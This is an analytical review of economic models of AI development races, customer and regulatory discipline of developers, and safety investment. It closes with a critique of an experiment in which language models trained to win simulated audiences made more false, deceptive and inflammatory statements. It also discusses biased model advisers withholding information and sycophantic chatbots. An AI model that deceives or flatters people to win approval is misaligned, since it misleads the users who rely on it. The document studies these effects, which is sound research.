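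Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers. One of them wins the prize whatever the pace, so delay no longer reduces the industry's chance of winning, and the rule can be set to reflect the whole hazard. An extra month is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.25% of the hazard, whereas a racing developer would need it to remove 33 times as much.

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
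|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The takeoff period still ends within six years because computing power keeps doubling, growing nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. Customers would have to pay for almost all of those chips, but Gan leaves service revenue out of the developers' payoff, so the model can't show whether they would. A rule that allows at most a year's delay seems easier to imagine, and it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that the full rule does.

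The contest and the externality reinforce each other. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first had to count all the hazard from their own research, the probability would fall to 33%, and then ending the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. Quoting only the 91% would therefore be misleading, because the contest's share depends on which problem is removed first. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders.

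### The inputs to Gan's model

Gan presents the figures as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. In the same example, the group also judged that a strict safety regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause in capability research would have this effect and chooses the pace of safety learning that produces it.

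Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions, including the division of computing power at full speed, the growth of computing power, the discount rate, and a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Gan then chooses the strength of the contest so that racing developers put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. Gan thus builds the 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe into the model. The model's results are the comparisons with that race, such as the 69 months under a common rule.

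These comparisons depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, a common rule reduces the probability to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If it is below about 11.8%, 50% is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest, because discounting and the externality alone push developers past 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, however.

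The benefit of delay also depends on how researchers learn about safety. Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at full speed needs no dedicated computing power and that researchers learn as much from a month of work early in the takeoff period as from a month late in it. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. If researchers can learn most of what matters only by studying the most capable models, an early delay would help less than Gan's figures imply.

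The common rule in this model maximises the developers' joint value. It excludes the benefits customers would get from earlier AI and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everybody else, so the best pace for the public could be faster or slower than the rule's.

### Restraint by one developer, audits and open publication

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three made the same cut. If one developer cuts to 5%, the probability falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three do. The rivals' response is also sensitive to the value of the prize. When one of three developers makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is worth less.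 Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race because each company remains free to choose its pace. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also raise their research share, to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. Gan stresses that a common rule at the same safety share would lower it much further, to 4.1%. But by the same figures, a 25% safety share across the industry reduces the danger slightly more than one developer's near-halt does, so a voluntary accord that raised safety spending would be worth having.

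In what Gan calls the ideal form of open source, every developer publishes its capability findings at once. All of them then share one frontier and none can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each developer's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and raises the hazard for everyone in the same proportion, so each developer has the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole. The developers therefore settle at the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

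Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A developer can withhold some research, and one that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits, can read whatever a developer publishes. Releasing an AI model's weights also falls short, because others get the finished model without necessarily learning how its developer trained it. Gan's model excludes harm from misuse of open models, since its catastrophe is mainly a loss of control by developers. So although it shows how full sharing could remove the motive to race, it gives little support to the claim that today's open-weight releases make AI development safer.

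### Whether danger deters racing

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, while each firm's capability can rise at any speed from 0 to 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the leading firm goes above it, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

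A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is lower than this difference, racing is worth the risk, and no agreement to follow the threshold forever can last. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing for a while, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

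With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The firms cannot sustain restraint at a hazard of 0.3, but they can at 1.2. At 0.9, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In this middle range, the firms can hold to the threshold if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from it. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which makes restraint easier to sustain. However, if capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

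Secrecy weakens the threat. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival reacts. With the values above (g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, restraint can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time under their formula. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, restraint can survive any delay. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones, so the delay exists in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it.

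Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, and they mainly use knowledge of how capable each team is to work out how much safety they need to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks an understanding by speeding up, but only if they see it happen. The repeated game seems the better description of companies that release several models a year and watch each other closely.

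In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even an enormous danger would not deter developers from deploying. Suppose a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, and that whoever deploys first, there is a probability q of a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. On average, a developer that wins gets the prize minus qD, and one that waits loses qD. The difference is the prize, so the size of D does not affect the choice. Tan concludes that developers may deploy even when they expect a net loss, and that this happens under a wider range of conditions as D grows. Tan proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize.

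Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a developer's restraint reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm determines how far capability exceeds safety, so it makes itself safer by pausing, and a larger disaster gives it a stronger reason to pause. In Tan's model, a race is already under way and waiting leaves the danger unchanged. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Gan's numbers fall in between, since one developer's near-halt removes 18 of 75 percentage points. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a developer far ahead of its rivals, while Tan's better fits one of several closely matched competitors.

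### Why the models disagree about the number of competitors

Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead finds that recklessness is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join. In Polborn's model, each player decides how few restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger in the competition that follows, but a catastrophe occurs if any player goes beyond an unknown safe limit. The risk therefore depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player's extra restrictions do not make anyone safer, so it loosens them, and all players end up at the same level.

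The benefit of going slightly further than the rest is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten, because a small lead rarely decides a contest among many. But each player also has less to lose in a catastrophe when there are more players, because its chance of winning the prize is smaller. Polborn notes that two players are the worst case if the prize is relatively small. The paper's equilibrium condition implies that three are worse than two if winning is worth more to the most ambitious player than avoiding the catastrophe is to a player who would lose the contest anyway.

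Much of the difference between Gan's and Polborn's models comes from one assumption about hazard. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so each of five developers accounts for a fifth of it and has less to fear from its own haste than one of two would. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others raises the whole risk by itself, regardless of how many others there are. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Competitive pressure then peaks at three developers and declines, which is closer to Polborn's result. Total risk still rises with every developer added, up to the five that Gan calculated, because each is another place where something can go wrong.

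*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about larger numbers of competitors than Polborn's earlier work. It argues that the danger from a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on market structure as well as technology. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can therefore improve welfare in some cases. Players in Polborn's earlier model could choose restraint without directly giving anything up, whereas these firms have to take resources from speed to make AGI safer.

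Mergers would have the opposite effect in a model where developers earn money from sales and there is no prize for arriving first. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) studies how AI development interacts with investment in renewable energy. A developer chooses how capable to make its model, and more capability needs more electricity. When two developers compete, they share the market and earn less from each improvement, so energy costs weigh more heavily in their choice. In markets of moderate size, competition can therefore restrain the growth of capability. In one calibrated example, once the potential market exceeds $170.5 billion, both developers push to the frontier even if some of their electricity comes from fossil fuels. Gui and Dai think a market that large is plausible, given that American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025.

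Their model concerns emissions and includes no catastrophe, so it does not refute Gan, but it does show that competition can put two different pressures on developers. Competition over prices reduces what a developer can earn from a better model, while competition for a prize that only one can win increases what it gains by being early. Frontier developers face both. Anthropic and OpenAI charge similar prices and watch each other's cuts, but investors also value them as possible winners of a much larger prize. A regulator who breaks up a dominant developer could weaken the incentive to scale that comes from selling a better model and strengthen the incentive that comes from racing for the prize.

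### What race models leave unmeasured

These models cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, because each takes the danger as an input and there is no record of past takeoffs to check it against. They also assume, without showing, that companies calculate correctly and care only about their own expected payoff. A chief executive who feared a catastrophe for its own sake would slow down sooner than the models predict, while one who thought the danger imaginary would not slow down at all.

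The models also describe a developer's caution with a single number, such as s, a research share, or a level of restraint. They address how much safety work developers do under competition, but not which values their AI systems end up with. A developer could spend heavily on safety and still train a system that flatters its users, but the equations don't include that outcome.

Some inputs could be at least partly measured. Gan inferred the contest strength of 0.075 from an assumed pace, not from sales. If customers readily leave an early product for a later and better one, the true figure is lower. Even without a common rule, halving it cuts the racing research share from 50% to 8%, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

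## When customers can discipline developers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks customers matter a great deal, though race models give them almost no role. He argues that if researchers learn how to make a model do what its developer intends, market forces and regulation will do more to shape the values of AI systems than developers' own values will.

Barnett argues that companies usually supply what their customers want, because otherwise a competitor will, and that the law restricts what they can sell. Both pressures already affected how OpenAI turned GPT-4 into a product. Barnett sees no reason for them to end as AI advances, since he expects systems to become more general bit by bit, without a "first AGI" in any meaningful sense. He thinks many people instead expect these pressures to end once someone builds AGI, leaving its values to depend almost entirely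 on the intentions of the team that got there first. If Barnett is right, people who want to influence AI values should worry less about the character of chief executives and more about market structure and law.

Barnett allows for exceptions. Training and running AI models has large economies of scale, so a few firms may come to dominate and be hard to unseat. A government could take over and monopolise AI development. Developers could also become rich enough to gain disproportionate political power. He thinks these possibilities justify some interest in developers' motives, but still expects those motives to play a fairly minor role.

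The argument works best for traits that customers notice. Few people would keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes their files. But customers put no pressure on developers over traits they never see, such as how a model behaves when it helps to train its successor, and they may reward a harmful trait if they mistake it for a good one. Barnett also assumes that developers want to please their customers, but some may want to influence customers instead.

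### Competition among biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study providers that want to influence the user. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. They ask whether competition can give the doctor advice as good as a perfectly loyal model would, even though no loyal model is on sale.

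The game has one user and k providers. The user chooses an action a, whose value depends on a state of the world y that she cannot observe, such as which disease the patient has. Her utility is u(a, y), on a scale from 0 to 1. Provider i has its own utility, Uᵢ(a, y), and the providers have information that she lacks. They care only about which action she takes, not whose advice she follows, and they don't compete for her money or attention.

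Each provider first commits to a rule that fixes how its model responds at every point in any conversation. This commitment represents training a model and releasing it with fixed weights. The user learns the rules, then decides what to ask and how to act on the answers. Collina and colleagues ask how well the user does in a Nash equilibrium among the providers.

The main assumption is the market alignment condition. It holds if there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

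| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The condition requires that some weighted mix of the providers' aims match the user's aims, with an error of at most ε. Nobody needs to know the weights. The drug companies can satisfy the condition exactly, because each drug has one manufacturer and the companies' biases cancel out in a simple average.

To see why the condition helps, suppose the user is doing much worse than she would with a loyal model. She would do better if some provider switched to the loyal model's way of conversing. The weighted average of the providers' utilities tracks hers, so it would rise too, which can happen only if at least one provider would gain by switching. The providers were therefore not in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the user gets within 2ε of what a loyal model would give her.

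This reasoning requires the user to end up with the same outcome whichever provider switches. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems that secure this in different ways:

- The user consults every provider, and a loyal one could tell her enough to identify the best action given everything that she and the providers know. She then takes that action no matter who told her, and the 2ε guarantee holds.
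- A loyal provider could bring her only close to knowing the value of each action. She must then report her beliefs honestly in every round and choose by a "softmax" rule, under which better-looking actions are more likely but not certain. Her information and the providers' must also overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who has the other. The guarantee weakens to allow for her remaining errors.
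- She tests all the providers, picks the one that serves her best on average and deals only with that one. Any provider that offered the loyal model's rule would win her, so the 2ε guarantee holds with no assumption about who knows what.

The softmax result has little practical use because its formula requires extremely long conversations. For a choice between two actions, it takes about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, with a 1% chance of failure. That is a worst case, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not show that they do. The version in which the user picks one provider is closest to how a hospital might buy software, with a trial period followed by a contract.

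Providers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the market alignment condition holds exactly (the weights do not need to add up to 1 in this example). If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports innocence whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty, which is the most false reports the judge will tolerate and still be willing to acquit. The judge then gets the verdict right only two times out of three. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would gain by exposing the false reports. A user who collects answers from several models is therefore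 not protected unless the models' developers have reason to expose each other's misleading answers.

### When all the providers lean the same way

Suppose a doctor will give treatment A unless she learns more. Two providers have trial data that she lacks, and the data show that B is better for this patient by 0.1. One provider is biased towards A and values B at 0.3 less than A. The other is biased towards B and values it at 0.5 more than A. With equal weights, −0.3 and +0.5 average 0.1, which matches the doctor's own value. The provider that favours B gains by showing her the data, so the other cannot hide the data from her.

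Suppose both gaps fall by 0.6, perhaps because both companies earn more from A. The gaps become −0.9 and −0.1. Both are negative, so any weighted average of them is also negative, and no weighting favours B. Both providers prefer the doctor to stay uninformed, so neither has a reason to speak up.

In general, if the common bias subtracts b, the gaps are −0.3 − b and 0.5 − b. Some provider still favours B as long as b is below 0.5. The result fails when the bias shared by all providers is larger than the differences between them. Adding providers doesn't help if the new ones share the bias. The drug companies' preferences cancel out when the doctor is choosing between their drugs, but not when the best treatment is to prescribe nothing. Similarly, all developers that bill by the token earn more from long answers, even if their managers disagree about other things.

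Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also arise by accident. If every developer tries to build a loyal model but makes its own random errors, the errors average out. By their formula, 335 providers would be enough with two actions, ten states, an error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. The formula gives every provider equal weight, and better-chosen weights could work with far fewer providers. It also assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers who train on similar text with similar methods may well make similar errors. Researchers can measure how similar the errors are in released models.

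### Tests of the market alignment condition

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they used GPT-4.1 mini as the "human" and told it to judge 1,000 scenarios as an everyday person with common sense. Another model rephrased that instruction 100 times to produce 100 slightly different personas. For MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, the target was real people's average rating of each film, and the personas were again 100 variants of one instruction. The researchers chose weights using part of each dataset and measured the error on the rest.

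With all 100 personas, the best non-negative mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 gave nearly the same reductions, 52% and 71%, so the gain did not come mainly from rescaling the scores. The mixes relied on about 18 personas for ETHICS and about 26 for MovieLens. Results were similar with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and an advocate of social justice for ETHICS, or fans of different film genres for MovieLens.

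These tests show that a combination of personas can match people well even when each persona matches them poorly, but they are much weaker evidence about companies. The personas were one model given different instructions, so they had no opposing commercial interests and may have shared the model's blind spots. On ETHICS, the same model also simulated the human, which makes a match easier. On MovieLens, a simple average of the personas did worse than the best single persona. That would be surprising if their errors were independent, and it suggests that many of them erred in the same direction relative to real viewers.

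The OpinionQA test used existing answers from real people and nine language models to Pew Research Center opinion surveys on subjects such as race, gender and climate. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 human respondents per survey and tried to reproduce each person's answers with a mix of the models' answers. The best non-negative mix consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is better evidence of diversity among models, but a model's survey answers are not the same as its developer's interest in what users do. A mix can also reduce squared error by hedging between answers. All three tests measure average error, whereas ε in the condition is the largest error over every action and state. The average could be small even when the largest error is not, for example if a model agrees with a patient about almost everything but is biased about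 the one drug its sponsor sells.

In a separate set of simulations, Collina and colleagues examined the equilibria using small payoff tables, some invented and one based on MovieLens ratings, with five or six providers each. Each provider started with the rule it would choose if it had no competitors, and the user picked the one that served her best. The others then took turns making offers that were better both for themselves and for her, until none could. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Her utility never fell below the level the theorem guarantees and was often well above it. In most cases, going from one provider to two brought a significant gain. But the simulated user could see exactly how well each provider would serve her, so the simulations do not show what happens when she can't.

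### Many users with different aims

The original model has a single user, or many who want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to users with different aims and find that the result depends on whether providers can treat those users differently.

If providers can tailor how their models converse with each user, as they can with a chatbot that has accounts and memory, they compete for each user separately. Under a version of the market alignment condition, every user then does nearly as well as they would with a loyal model that knows only what all the providers know. The guarantee doesn't cover information that only one provider has.

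If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which no model reveals anything useful. A provider may want to help one user but stay silent because another would use the same information in a way the provider dislikes. The same-model requirement describes open-weight models and anonymous access, although businesses can retrain open weights for their own purposes. A stricter condition restores the guarantee under some further assumptions. In a test on OpinionQA that treated demographic groups as the users, the stricter condition fitted about 40% less well than the weaker one. A new user with unusual aims can also break the guarantee for everyone else when all users share one model, but not when each has a personalised one.

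### Investment in safety

Developers and the businesses that build on their models also decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model covers errors of this sort and excludes catastrophic risks.

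The provider first collects an amount n of safety data. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds an amount k of its own data, and competes for customers. Accidents cost each firm b/N^β per unit sold, where N = k + n^ρ is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how fast data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's business. Although the firms pay for accidents, the provider benefits from preventing them because it can charge more for a safer model.

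If a data point costs λ, a firm keeps adding data until the last point saves only what it costs. Its target is therefore

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its unit costs. If the provider has already reached the target, the firm adds nothing.

Competition affects A in two ways. A firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals, which gives it more reason to prevent accidents. But rivals also leave each firm with fewer sales, so lower costs per sale are worth less to it. With two firms, the target falls as their products become more alike, until the similarity measure γ reaches two thirds, and then rises. Adding firms always lowers each firm's target.

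Having more firms has the opposite effect on the provider, because one improvement to its model benefits them all. Suppose β is 1, γ and ρ are 0.5, and firms pay by subscription. Increasing the number of firms from two to ten then lowers each firm's safety target by a third but raises the safety level the provider would reach on its own by 30%. Total safety is the higher of that target and that level. Competition downstream therefore makes products less safe when the firms finish the safety work and safer when the provider does it all.

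Tsoy compares the firms' choices with two benchmarks. Firms always aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains partly by taking business from the others. Whether they also aim for more than would maximise "market welfare", which adds consumers' benefits to industry profit, depends on competition. They do if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of firms. This never happens with two firms, and at γ = 0.5 it takes at least eight.

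Market welfare leaves out harm to consumers that firms do not pay for, so this does not mean that firms are too safe. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix. If accidents cost consumers as much as they cost firms, and enough safety data could eliminate that harm, the formulas imply that firms aim for too little safety, no matter how many firms compete. If some harm remains no matter how much data anyone collects, the optimal level of safety is lower, because safer models reduce production costs, which leads firms to sell more and increases the number of remaining accidents.

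The provider tends to invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. When the firms are also investing, with subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so total safety doesn't fall, but this costs them more than it would have cost the provider. They would all gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each firm bargains with it separately.

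Tsoy's firms respond to competition more cautiously than Gan's developers because each firm bears the full loss from its own accidents instead of sharing it with its rivals. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which firms can threaten to leave, and this lowers the fees but doesn't change investment in safety. If that is right, customers who can switch may get a cheaper product but not a safer one.

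### Judging, switching and bearing the harm

Customers can discipline developers only if they can judge what they are buying. Collina and colleagues assume a user who knows exactly how well each provider will serve her. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) compares a market of such users with one in which people see each provider's value only roughly. Under the softmax rule, if one of two providers is better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it attracts 88% of customers when the parameter that measures their precision is 20. When the parameter is 2, the better provider attracts only 55% and has much less reason to pay for the improvement.

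Customers who misjudge quality at random weaken developers' incentive to improve it, but if their mistakes are consistent, they also reward developers for something other than quality. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a person who asks whether to leave a marriage may judge the advice by how pleasant it was to hear. Developers who train on users' approval may reinforce that preference. Such advice does not always harm users, however. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot that tended to side with people's initial leanings still made the average participant's behaviour less polarised.

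Customers must also be able to leave. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) treats the rates at which users stay or switch as feedback to developers, and notes that people can also turn to a different kind of product, such as a search engine. But it warns that popularity signals may concentrate the market further, since people who choose what others use will not notice a better newcomer. Switching is also harder for businesses that have built their software around one model, and for individuals whose chatbot remembers them. Personalisation strengthens the guarantee in Collina and colleagues' follow-up, where users lose nothing by switching, but in practice a user who changes provider may have to start again with a model that has no information about them.

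Customers can discipline a developer only if the people who choose the product also bear the harm it does. Travellers do not choose the chatbot their travel agency uses, although they can choose another agency. Often the victim has no dealings with the seller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that a user makes of someone without their consent.

When customers want help with something that harms other people, competition will make things worse even if they are well informed and free to leave. Under the theorems, a user gets nearly as much help as a perfectly loyal model would give, whatever she wants to do, including posting fake reviews of her shop.

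Barnett's argument includes regulation as well as customers, and regulation has to provide most of the discipline when the harm falls on outsiders. In Tsoy's model, fines increase safety investment by raising b, the part of the accident cost that firms can reduce. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes the fees but not the investment, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability for harm that nobody currently pays for usually increases investment, unless most of that harm can't be prevented and the cost mainly shrinks the business.

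## Experiments that train models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win sales, votes and likes from a simulated audience that had to judge by the models' descriptions alone. The models usually became more popular, but usually also made more false or inflammatory statements. These results support the claim that training a model for approval can make it less honest, whether or not it has a rival, better than they support El and Zou's broader conclusion that market competition risks becoming a race to the bottom.

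### Three tasks and two training methods

El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open-weight models that are small by current standards. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, short campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou told them to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

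Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 personas, who included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning has four steps:

1. The model writes two messages about the same item, each preceded by its reasoning.
2. Each persona reads both messages, writes down its thoughts and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the message that most personas chose, together with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other.
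4. They train the model to make the winning text more likely.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two messages. A persona might write that it liked the detail about battery life but found the ending pushy, which gives the model more information than a vote does.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on the test items. An even contest gives each side 50%, so the table shows gains in percentage points above 50.

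| Model and training method | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o answer questions, called probes, about each message. The misrepresentation probe tests for unfair or deceptive trade practices. The disinformation probes test for figures that are not in the source, and the populism probe tests for charged phrases such as "take back". The last probe tests for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts. The next table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

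| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
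| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts. With text feedback, the number of Llama posts with invented figures fell from about 80 to 57 out of 1,024, while the number for Qwen rose from 17 to 49. The two models ended up close together, perhaps because this audience likes a certain amount of numerical detail.

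### How the headline figures were chosen

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales rose 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which came with a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and 5.9 points with text feedback, which came with the 14.0% rise. The 14.0% is a relative increase in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. That is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Since every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, the trained model took a larger share of sales without increasing the total.

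For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points from text feedback with a 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populism. Those rises came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Readers will naturally assume that each gain and the rises reported with it describe one model. Mixing the results doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since disinformation from the Llama model with the 4.9-point gain rose by 26.2%, more than the abstract's 22.3%. The social media figures come from a single model, Qwen with text feedback, but its 188.6% rise in disinformation is the largest in the table.

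El and Zou ran each probe three times. The repeated runs measure how consistently GPT-4o grades the messages, but not whether repeating the training would produce the same changes. Qwen's rise from 17 to 49 posts is too large to be explained by which articles happened to be selected, but several of the smaller changes could be.

### Checks with people and with another audience

El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training on text feedback. Among 38 participants who passed attention checks, the trained model won 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with simulated shoppers. The result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the statistical test treats the choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them.

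This check confirms that people liked the trained model's descriptions, but not that misleading content was the reason. In the simulation, training added flagged misrepresentation to only about 0.3% of Llama's pitches. Even if every such pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. The rest must come from better writing or from exaggeration that the probe did not flag. A company might therefore be able to filter out the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the extra sales.

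The probes are reasonably accurate but narrow. El and Zou compared each one with human judgments of 20 messages. Four of the five scored about 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The probe for unsafe encouragement scored 0.75 because it missed four of ten harmful messages. Half the messages in these samples were harmful, but most of the probes flagged only a few in a hundred during the experiment, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of the measured harm. The disinformation probes also miss false claims that contain no numbers. Populism is a debatable harm, but El and Zou defend including it because they think populist language oversimplifies issues and deepens division.

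The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models still won more often, but harm fell in seven of the 20 comparisons, compared with two for the film characters. Misrepresentation and populism rose by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, while disinformation in elections did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

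### Competition or optimisation for approval

During training, both messages come from the same model. No rival learns from its losses, lowers its price or points out a false claim. A monopolist could use the same procedure by showing customers two drafts and keeping the one they prefer. The experiment therefore tests training a model to win approval, and competition matters only as a reason for a company to train a model this way.

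To separate the effect of competition from the effect of learning from customers, researchers could train four versions of each model. The first would learn from a randomly chosen message in each pair, which would show what fine-tuning does without any selection. This version is needed because Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its sales hardly did, so the audience's preferences may not explain that rise. The second would be a sole seller that learns from whether customers buy or keep their money. The third would face a fixed rival, and the fourth would face a rival that also learns. If the sole seller became as dishonest as the versions with rivals, competition would not be the cause.

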